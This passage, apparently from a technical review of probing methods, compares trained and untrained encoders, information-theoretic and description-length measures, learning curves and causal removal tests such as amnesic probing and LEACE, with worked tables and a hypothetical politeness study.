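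They then froze the encoder and used some known pairs to fit canonical correlation analysis, a linear method that finds correlated directions in two sets of vectors. They tested whether this method could find the exact counterpart of a new movement among 4,384 candidates, where chance is 0.023 per cent.

| Pairs used for fitting | Trained encoder | Untrained encoder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67% | 7% | 60 points |
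| 20,942 | 96% | 74% | 22 points |

With enough pairs, the untrained encoder did better than the trained one had with 256. Both formats come from the same recordings, so random weights can preserve information they share, which the fitted map can then find. With all the pairs, a more restricted map, which can only rotate or reflect one set of vectors to match the other, gave 82 per cent for the trained encoder and 37 per cent for the untrained one. Using fewer pairs and using a more restricted map both made the benefit of training easier to see.

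The plant recordings show a similar pattern. Kirk and colleagues compared their pretrained network with a frozen copy that had random weights, scoring both with a correlation that also penalizes systematic errors. On the six species with the most labels, the random network scored 0.282 and pretraining added 0.043. On the other 29 species, the random network scored 0.014 and pretraining added 0.115. This is weaker evidence than the motion experiment because the two groups of species may differ in more than their number of labels. A single score at one sample size can hide most of what pretraining contributes, which is a reason to look at the whole learning curve.

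### How fitting the head can create a gap

A gap between two encoders can also come from the way their heads were fitted. Dani and Liebe (2026) reported large improvements in detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings after further training the last block of two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset. On one dataset, CHB-MIT, this appeared to raise AUROC (on a 0–100 scale) by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod.

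Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, examined the released code and found two problems. The adaptation step loaded the pretrained weights only if the user set an option that none of the supplied files set. By default, the "adapted" encoder therefore started from random weights and was compared with a pretrained one. For CBraMod, the head also read from a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout still on.

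When Johny and Sankoorikal started from the pretrained weights and read the encoder's own output, the gain on the same patients was −0.6 points for BIOT and +0.01 for CBraMod. CBraMod scored 92.0 without adaptation, above the 83.7 originally reported with it. No setting they tried reproduced the whole original results table, so the exact source of the published numbers remains uncertain.

The default code could produce a large gain because random weights happened to do very well on this test, which had only two patients. A head on an untrained BIOT scored 90.1, against 55.0 for a head on the pretrained one. The untrained encoder's advantage disappeared across five other splits of the patients. An untrained baseline beside the original results would have shown that the "adapted" encoder did little more than random weights can.

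Part of the 35-point difference came from how the heads were trained. The untrained BIOT's embeddings were 3.5 to 11 times as large as the pretrained ones, and every head used the same learning rate for ten passes through the data. The optimizer, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the same amount per step whatever the size of the embeddings, so a head's predictions change more slowly on smaller embeddings, and the head may still be far from its best when training stops. When Johny and Sankoorikal tuned both heads, the difference shrank to 12.2 points.

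Tuning also removed most of the gains BIOT still had after they corrected the starting weights. They searched 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for every encoder and trained for up to 500 passes, stopping when the validation score no longer improved. Both columns below use the same frozen embeddings.

| Data | Gain from adaptation, fixed head settings | Gain from adaptation, tuned heads |
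|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five divisions of the patients | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena, a second dataset | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered signals | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original division, rescaled signals | +8.8 | +0.6 |

On Siena, tuning alone raised the unadapted encoder from 51.3 to 73.6. The 9.2-point gain had been a difference between two badly trained heads.

Johny and Sankoorikal also ran a simple version of the scrambled-data baseline, adapting BIOT to random noise with the same mean and spread as the real signals. With the fixed head settings on Siena, adapting to noise produced 7.6 points of the 9.2-point gain, so most of the gain didn't require brain recordings.

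Their results rule out large benefits from adaptation in these settings, but not small ones. Across the 18 comparisons with tuned heads, the gains ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and the other six were inconclusive.

In the politeness study, the researcher can guard against this by standardising each encoder's embeddings and tuning each head separately, using the same range of settings and the same validation texts. The same applies to the untrained copy, because a badly fitted head on it would exaggerate the value of pretraining.

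### An easy benchmark doesn't make an encoder poor

An untrained encoder can score well simply because the benchmark is easy. An untrained PointNet gets 99.8 per cent of the magnesium decays right, so no pretrained encoder can beat it by much, however much it has learned. A tie on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether pretraining contributed anything.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra found good evidence for this reply in 17 datasets for testing text encoders on grammar and meaning. They report that many test items also appear in the training data, and that a simple lookup solves 97 per cent of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank. They removed the items that a lookup could solve and compared BERT with an untrained copy on the rest.

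For part-of-speech tagging with a hidden-layer head, their published figures imply accuracies of about 97 per cent for BERT and 83 for the untrained copy before the removal. After it, they were 84 and 49, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35. With this kind of head, BERT led on all 17 datasets, by 6 to 55 points, though for one dataset they balanced the classes instead of removing items. Many of the near-ties in earlier studies may have come from the test items rather than from a lack of information in the encoders.

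The larger gap may not come entirely from BERT's grammatical knowledge, because words that are rare or absent in the head's training data may still have appeared in BERT's pretraining data. BERT's lead also depended on the head. When the task was to decide whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, BERT led by 1.3 points with a linear head and by 6.7 with a head that had a hidden layer.

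A weak untrained baseline can also mislead. The untrained ResNet was at chance on boron because its random layers obscured information that the untrained PointNet left accessible. A large lead over the untrained ResNet would show that training had made the information available, but not that the task required anything sophisticated. Simple surface features are a useful second check because they don't depend on the architecture.

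In the politeness study, if no predictor can exceed an R² of 0.65, encoder A's lead of 0.04 over its untrained copy is more than half of the possible improvement over that copy. To test whether the lead is real, the researcher could collect more texts, focusing on ones whose politeness isn't obvious from the wording, such as sarcastic thanks. She should choose them by a rule fixed in advance, because dropping texts that the untrained encoder predicted well would lower its score regardless of what A had learned.

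## Whether learning the task differs from reading the representation

Pimentel and colleagues argue that "learning the task" and "reading the representation" mean the same thing once one measures information, so they reject the choice between them.

1. Probing an embedding R for a target T means estimating the mutual information between them, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the target in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embedding.
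2. Every head gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a head that predicts better gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the best head they can find, however complex.
3. If every input has its own embedding, the embedding holds exactly as much information about the target as the input does.
4. A head that learns the task has therefore only found information that the embedding already held.

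The second step follows from the usual training loss. If the head gives the true label t a probability q(t | r), its average loss is

average of −log q(t | r) = H(T | R) + error

where the error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the head's. This divergence is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss can't exceed I(T; R).

The third step uses the data-processing inequality, which holds that computing something from an input S can't add information about T. Anyone who knows S can work out R = f(S), so

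I(T; S) = I(T; S, R) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R) ≥ I(T; R)

If no two inputs share an embedding, f has an inverse and S = f⁻¹(R). Applying the inequality to the inverse gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), so the two mutual informations are equal.

In the politeness study, if the ratings are normally distributed, a head that scores R² shows that the embedding contains at least ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits of information about the rating. The three scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 give lower bounds of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63 bits. But if all three encoders give each text its own embedding, the true amount is the same for all of them, and the bounds differ only because some heads predict the ratings better.

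### Do the premises hold?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text-generating models. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out zero everywhere by constructing weights for which the vectors differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability 1, and gradient descent doesn't lead to one. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions.

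The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which isn't a decoder-only model, and it assumes exact arithmetic. Real embeddings have limited precision. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the possible texts of about 790 tokens outnumber these values, so some long texts must share a vector. Assuming that each short text has a unique vector is still reasonable. This assumption also holds for networks with random weights, so mutual information can't distinguish encoder A from its untrained copy.

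The second premise is correct if "better" means a lower loss on new data. A larger head isn't always better in this sense, because a large head trained on 400 texts may overfit and give a looser bound than a small one.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited data and computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their premise and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation.

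### Control functions and information gain

Instead of randomising labels, Pimentel and colleagues apply a control function c to the embedding, which removes some of its information. Their controls replace each word's contextual embedding with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information that this removes:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R))

They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. One control used fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors, and the other learned a vector for each word from the labelled data. For each estimate, they trained 50 heads with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's part of speech in four of the languages.

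| Language | Before seeing anything | Given BERT | Given fastText | Given learned word vectors | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9 per cent of the total entropy. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent.

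These percentages make BERT's contribution look smaller than it is, because word identity alone removes most of the uncertainty. For English dependency labels, 1.00 bit of uncertainty remains with fastText and 0.45 with BERT, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves.

The negative gains can't be real, since the data-processing inequality rules them out. They arise because the estimate subtracts one loss from another, and each loss includes its own head's error:

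estimated gain = true gain + error of the control's head − error of BERT's head

The difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound, so better heads don't always move the estimate in a known direction.

The two controls each give every word its own vector, so in theory both hold the same information about the tags, but their estimates for Turkish differ by 0.65 bits. In fastText, one of the controls, pretraining places similar words near one another, so a head can generalise to words that are rare or missing in the labelled data. With the other control, the head has to learn about each word from its labels.

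Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction, which they don't try to define.

### Usable information

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes information content and ease of extraction as "different objects". Xu and colleagues make the second one precise by restricting the reader to a chosen family of heads, V. They define usable information as

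I_V(R → T) = (lowest loss in V without the embedding) − (lowest loss in V with it)

If V contains every possible head, this is ordinary mutual information. For a linear regression head, it is closely related to R². Suppose each head in V predicts a normal distribution with mean w·h + b and variance ½. Its loss on a rating y is then (y − w·h − b)² plus a constant. The lowest average loss without the embedding is the variance of y plus the same constant, so

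I_V = variance of y − lowest mean squared error = R² × variance of y

A linear head's R² is therefore already an estimate of usable information.

Usable information can increase when an encoder processes its input. Suppose a text is rude if its words are harsh or its tone is ironic, but not both, since harsh words meant ironically are friendly banter. Let a, b and y be 1 for harsh, ironic and rude texts respectively, and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations of a and b equally common. Then y is the exclusive-or of a and b.

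One encoder outputs (a, b). Half of the harsh texts are rude, and so are half of the others, and the same is true of ironic texts. The target is uncorrelated with both numbers, so the best linear head always predicts ½ and has an R² of 0. A second encoder outputs (a, b, ab). Now

y = a + b − 2ab

and a linear head has an R² of 1. Both embeddings determine y completely, so both have one bit of mutual information with it. But usable information rises from 0 to 0.25, the variance of y, because the second encoder has already multiplied a by b.

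Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information and violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that such processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.

A head with two hidden units removes the difference between the encoders, because it can compute the target from the first one:

y = max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

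*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it. In this example, rudeness can be computed from the first encoder's output, and whether it also counts as encoded depends on whether the head may have a hidden layer.

Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a family of limited complexity, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of examples grows. But their guarantee is loose for small datasets. Consider linear heads with bounded weights, and embeddings and ratings scaled to length at most 1. With 400 examples, the guarantee allows an error of about 1.6 at 90 per cent confidence, although the quantity being estimated can't exceed 0.5. Reducing this error limit to 0.1 would take about 100,000 examples.

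Usable information can also be measured relative to a baseline, such as text length. The researcher could compare the lowest loss that a family of heads achieves from length alone with the lowest loss it achieves from length and the embedding together. The difference is the usable information that the embedding adds beyond length for that family.

The definition does not account for how many labels it takes to find the best head in the family. Two encoders could have the same usable information even if finding the best head takes 50 ratings for one and 50,000 for the other.

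### Counting the bits in the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure, description length, that includes the effort a probe needs to learn the task. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the embeddings but only the sender has the labels. If the embeddings make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short.

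Their online code works in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block without a head, at log₂ K bits per label for K equally likely labels.
2. Both sides train the same head, with the same random seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the head's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the head gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until all the labels have been sent.

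If t₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers all later labels, and each q comes from the head trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose 400 texts carry the label "polite" or "rude". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Texts sent | Head trained on | Bits per label, encoder A | Bits for the block, A | Bits per label, untrained copy | Bits for the block, untrained copy |
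|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Nothing | 1.00 | 25 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 26–50 | 25 texts | 0.72 | 18 | 0.96 | 24 |
| 51–100 | 50 texts | 0.60 | 30 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 101–200 | 100 texts | 0.54 | 54 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 201–400 | 200 texts | 0.51 | 102 | 0.60 | 120 |
| Total | | | 229 | | 289 |

Suppose that after training on all 400 texts, both heads are 85 per cent accurate on new ones, with a loss of 0.50 bits per label. Sending the labels still takes 60 more bits with the untrained copy.

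If the sender and receiver both already had the final head, sending the 400 labels would take about 200 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the code as the description length of the model, which here is 29 bits for encoder A and 89 for the untrained copy. This length measures how much each head learned from the labels. Both heads learned from them, but the head on the untrained copy had to learn about three times as much.

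The code also works for numerical ratings if both sides agree to round them to a fixed precision. The choice of precision adds the same number of bits for every encoder, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The order of the texts affects the total code length, especially in small datasets, so the researcher should average over several random orders.

Voita and Titov also used a second method, the variational code, which transmits the head's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. This method removes unneeded hidden units during training. On ELMo's first layer, a head that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units when trained on real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

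### What code lengths add to accuracy

The table gives the results of the online code for part-of-speech tagging, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real tags | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the head is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels take far more bits to send. Eight of ten head designs were more accurate on the random labels, and all ten needed fewer bits to send the real tags.

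Hewitt and Liang found higher accuracy on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers and higher selectivity on the second. With code lengths, the ranking of the layers still depends on whether one subtracts the control. The real tags have a shorter code on the first layer, but the gap between the random and real codes is larger on the second.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights, and argued that code length separates the two much better than accuracy does. Their figures support this less clearly when one looks at errors instead of accuracy. These are results for the first layer, again with the online code:

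| Task | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Ratio | Code, trained | Code, untrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.0 | 192 | 294 | 1.5 |
| Phrase type | 13.6% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.9 |
| Named entities | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.3 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Coreference | 7.1% | 9.3% | 1.3 | 51 | 65 | 1.3 |

The untrained version makes about twice as many mistakes, although the accuracies, 95.7 and 97.8 per cent, look close. The ratio of code lengths is about equal to the ratio of errors on these tasks and on the other three in the study. The strongest case for description length is therefore the comparison with random labels, where it reverses the order.

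Ray Choudhury and Kalra raise a theoretical objection. For a simple model with p parameters and a large number n of examples, the standard approximation of the model's code length is (p/2) log n. This doesn't depend on the embeddings, so they ask what a difference in code length between two encoders would mean.

A partial answer is that the rest of the code, the bits needed to encode the labels given the model, still depends on the embeddings. The approximation also appears to be far off for these heads. A linear head with 768 inputs and 48 tags has about 37,000 weights. With the 2.07 million training examples in the part-of-speech data, the formula gives about 387,000 bits for the model alone. Voita and Titov's entire code for the same dataset was 192,000 bits, even though their head was larger than a linear one. Their practical objection is stronger, since ordinary accuracy was usually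 enough once they had removed the test items that a lookup could solve.

### One learning curve, several measures

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that all of these measures come from the same learning curve, which plots a head's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. The usual held-out loss is the height of the curve at one number of labels. Description length is the area under the curve up to that number. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches with unlimited labels and a sufficiently flexible head.

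These measures can rank encoders differently, and the ranking can change with the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues trained heads to recognise handwritten digits from three inputs: features from a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and a compressed code from a network trained to reconstruct digits.

| Measure | Photograph features | Pixels | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
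| Loss with 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the compressed code has the lowest loss and the shortest description length. With 31,936 labels, it has the highest loss, but its description length is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels because its loss was so low early on.

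Whitney and colleagues prefer to fix a target loss and measure how many labels a head needs to reach it, as in the last row. If the data runs out before the head reaches that loss, the result is only a lower limit on the number of labels, which prevents a premature ranking. They also define surplus description length, the area between the loss curve and the target loss. Unlike ordinary description length, it stops growing once the head reaches the target loss.

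Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a similar idea to whole datasets. They estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, most simply by measuring the area under the loss curve above the final loss. In the politeness example, the corresponding areas are the 29 and 89 bits.

For the politeness study, the researcher could train heads on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 ratings and estimate how many each encoder needs to reach an R² of 0.5. If encoder A needs 60 and its untrained copy needs 300, pretraining has reduced the number of ratings required by 240, even if the scores at 400 are nearly the same. She should tune the head at each size, because a penalty that suits 400 ratings may be too weak for 25. The result will still depend on the learning method, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

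Their most extreme example shows this dependence clearly. The target is whether a hidden subset of d bits contains an odd number of ones, which extends exclusive-or to more bits. One representation is a copy of the answer that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw bits. The noisy copy is useful immediately but never gives perfect predictions. The raw bits give perfect predictions after slightly more than d examples if the learner uses Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations. A learner designed to look for this kind of rule has an enormous advantage over one that isn't.

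### Similarity also depends on the family

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) extend usable information to comparisons between encoders in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They choose a family of maps, use the best one to predict one encoder's embeddings from the other's, and compute R². They repeat this in the other direction and take the lower score, so that an encoder with strictly more information doesn't count as similar to one with less.

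A family of maps scores at least as high as any smaller family it contains, because it includes every map in the smaller one. Almudévar and Ortega compared layers of many image networks using rotations alone, rotations with uniform scaling, and general affine maps. The scores rose in that order for every pair they compared.

Suppose one embedding is two independent numbers with variance 1, and another is the same two numbers with the first multiplied by 10. Their similarity is 1 if affine maps are allowed, because an affine map can undo the stretch exactly, but only 0.60 if the map is limited to rotation and uniform scaling.

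CKA also has a family of maps, though it is implicit. Across the pairs of layers in the study, CKA closely followed the score for rotations with uniform scaling (R² = 0.937). A low CKA between encoders A and B therefore means that their representations differ when only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed. Stitching results also depend on which maps the stitching layer can learn.

At the other extreme, if we allow every possible map, any two encoders that give each text a unique embedding are perfectly similar on a given set of texts. Encoder A would then count as identical to its untrained copy, as it did under mutual information.

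### No family is neutral

Linear heads add little of their own, but they still favour properties that an encoder stores along straight lines, as the exclusive-or example shows. Decision trees have a different bias. They usually split on one number at a time, so rotating the embeddings can make a property much harder for them to learn while leaving an unpenalised linear head's predictions unchanged. Avoiding trained parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes, an extraction algorithm without parameters can bring in its own structural assumptions.

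Where the encoder ends and the head begins is also a choice. For the family of heads that run encoder A on raw text and then apply a linear map, the text has exactly as much usable information about politeness as A's embeddings have for linear heads. The predictions are the same, and A is simply counted as part of the head. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that information alone can't determine how much credit the encoder and the head each deserve. Freezing A and limiting what comes after it does determine this, but the answer depends on the limit.

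Researchers still disagree about how to limit the head's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most accurate head, while many studies keep to linear ones. In later work that Belinkov describes, Pimentel and others recommend reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of heads. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether the information is present, whether a linear head can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires, which can't all be determined from a single score.

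Some studies now state this limit in their conclusions. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) trained regression heads, from ridge regression to boosted nonlinear models, to predict features of optimisation problems from language models' frozen embeddings. It interprets a good score as evidence that the chosen family of heads can decode a feature, not as proof that the language model computes it.

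To build a filter that flags rude messages, the researcher should use the heads she could deploy and the number of ratings she can collect. To find out what pretraining contributed, she should check whether the gap between the learning curves of A and its untrained copy remains with a larger family of heads. To find out what encoder A itself can do with politeness, she should examine how its later layers use the representation, since they were not trained on her ratings.

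## Whether the model itself uses what the head decodes

Suppose encoder A has twelve layers and the politeness head reads the vectors at layer 8. The encoder's predictions for missing words are r(h(x)), where h(x) is the layer 8 vectors for a text x and r is everything after them. The head's score and the results of its controls and baselines don't depend on r, so they would stay the same if someone replaced r with layers that didn't use politeness. A head that passes all the controls therefore shows only that politeness is decodable at layer 8.

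Within one sentence, a head can decode information from many vectors in which the model does not use it. For example, heads can decode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from BERT's vectors for all the words in the sentence. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, changed those vectors and found that BERT uses this information only in the vectors for the subject and the words that agree with it. The probing metrics in use at the time could not identify those words.

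### Properties that could not help in training

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on tasks for which a chosen property was useless. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense can't help classify these pairs, because it never varies. They built similar control datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the full data.

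They then froze each encoder and trained a head to tell past from present, or singular from plural, on a separate set of sentences that included both forms. The table gives the head's accuracy for one encoder design. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, full data | Pretrained word vectors, control data | Random word vectors, full data | Random word vectors, control data |
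|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The heads decoded the property about equally well whether or not it could have helped the model. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the heads still did better than chance when the word vectors were initialized randomly.

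The control datasets were imperfect because the rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the encoder had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a head could still detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less information about the c. Training penalises an encoder for wrong answers, not for keeping useless information, so a harmless property can remain in the vectors.

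### Removing the direction that a head uses

To find out whether r uses politeness, the researcher has to change h(x) and run r on the result. A removal test does this in four steps:

1. Train a linear head on the vectors at layer 8, and divide its weights w by their length to get a direction u.
2. Replace each vector h with h′ = h − (h·u)u. This sets its component along u to zero and leaves everything else unchanged.
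3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and measure how the encoder's behaviour changes. For politeness, one could compare its guesses for the gap in "Could you ___ send me the file?" Removing a random direction gives a baseline.
4. Train a new head on h′ and test it on held-out texts, to see whether politeness is really gone.

The head must take as input the same vectors that the researcher changes. Many text embeddings are averages over all the words in a text, and an encoder trained to fill in missing words may never use such an average.

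Researchers often leave out the last step. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that without it, the test can't establish whether a model needs a property. He studied small sequence models trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After he removed the head's direction, a new head on a transformer's first layer scored 1.000 on brackets, the same as before. On parity, a new head on Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before. In 58 of 60 runs, the new head scored within 0.02 of the original.

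The models' own behaviour varied much more. Removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by no more than 4.9 per cent on parity and permutations. The property was still present after the removal in both cases, so these results don't support either of the usual conclusions, that the model needs the property for brackets or that it doesn't use it for parity and permutations.

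Jiang's simplest example is an embedding that stores the target twice, h = (y, y). If the head uses the first number, removing the head's direction leaves (0, y), and a new head can still read y from the second number. After the removal, the model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first number and doesn't change if they read the second.

For a regression head one can see exactly what remains. Let c be the list of covariances between each number in the embedding and the rating. After the removal, these covariances are

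c − (c·u)u

which is zero only if the head's weights point along c. Least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so they usually point elsewhere, and a new head has something left to use. Removing the direction of c itself leaves no covariance at all, and the best linear head can then only predict the mean. In Jiang's example c points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). The researcher should train the new head on fresh texts, because on the texts used to calculate c it will find nothing by construction.

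### Removing everything a linear head can find

The usual remedy, iterative nullspace projection, is to repeat the first two steps until no linear head beats chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to the 768-number vectors from which BERT's output layer predicts words. The input included the word BERT was predicting, and BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

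| Property | Head's accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
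| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Heads could decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its pretraining, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase ends slightly in that setting. Across the six properties, the head's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although with so few properties only a correlation of nearly 0.9 would have been statistically significant.

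The dependency result is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests with two methods that change the embeddings less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class, which is the counterpart of removing c. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets.

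| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. With the gentler methods, random removals did almost no damage, so the remaining drops are good evidence that BERT uses these properties. How much it uses them is less certain, because removing dependency labels caused a 15-point drop with mean projection and a 7-point drop with LEACE. The layer where the effect appears can also depend on the method. In *LEACE* (2023), erasing parts of speech from BERT had its main effect at layer 11, while with iterative projection the main effect was at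 layer 6.

Jiang also used iterative projection, and it reversed his results for parity and permutations. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4 per cent. But Jiang also checked whether the erasure was complete, and often it was not, which limits what these results show. In most of these combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the head fell to chance. For one recurrent network on parity, a new head was still 86 per cent accurate on average after the erasure. The evidence is clearest for two versions of Mamba-2, where the head did fall to chance and the models lost 97 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance.

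Two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on parity lost 71 and 89 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for random subspaces. Only 4 of 16 runs at this scale reached chance. In one run of a small Mamba model, removing 23 directions stopped a linear head from decoding parity, but the model still solved the task perfectly well.

### Regression heads and directions the model ignores

A test can also fail because the head found the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear regression heads to predict people's birth years from vectors in the language model Llama-2-7B. To test a head's direction, they took, for example, the vector for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its component along that direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

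On held-out names, the unpenalised head had an R² of about 0.62, but swapping values along its direction left the squared error between the model's prediction and the new decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along a ridge head's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and swapping along a direction trained specifically for this purpose reduced it to 6.4. The model did use a direction for birth year, but the unpenalised head had not found it.

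The reason is in the weights. Along a principal component with variance σ², whose covariance with the target is k, the head's weight is

k/(σ² + λ/n)

With no penalty, the head gives a large weight to a direction that has a tiny covariance with the target if the variance along that direction is tiny too. Such low-variance directions can dominate the head even if the model never uses them. The penalty limits their weights by setting a minimum for the denominator that divides the covariance.

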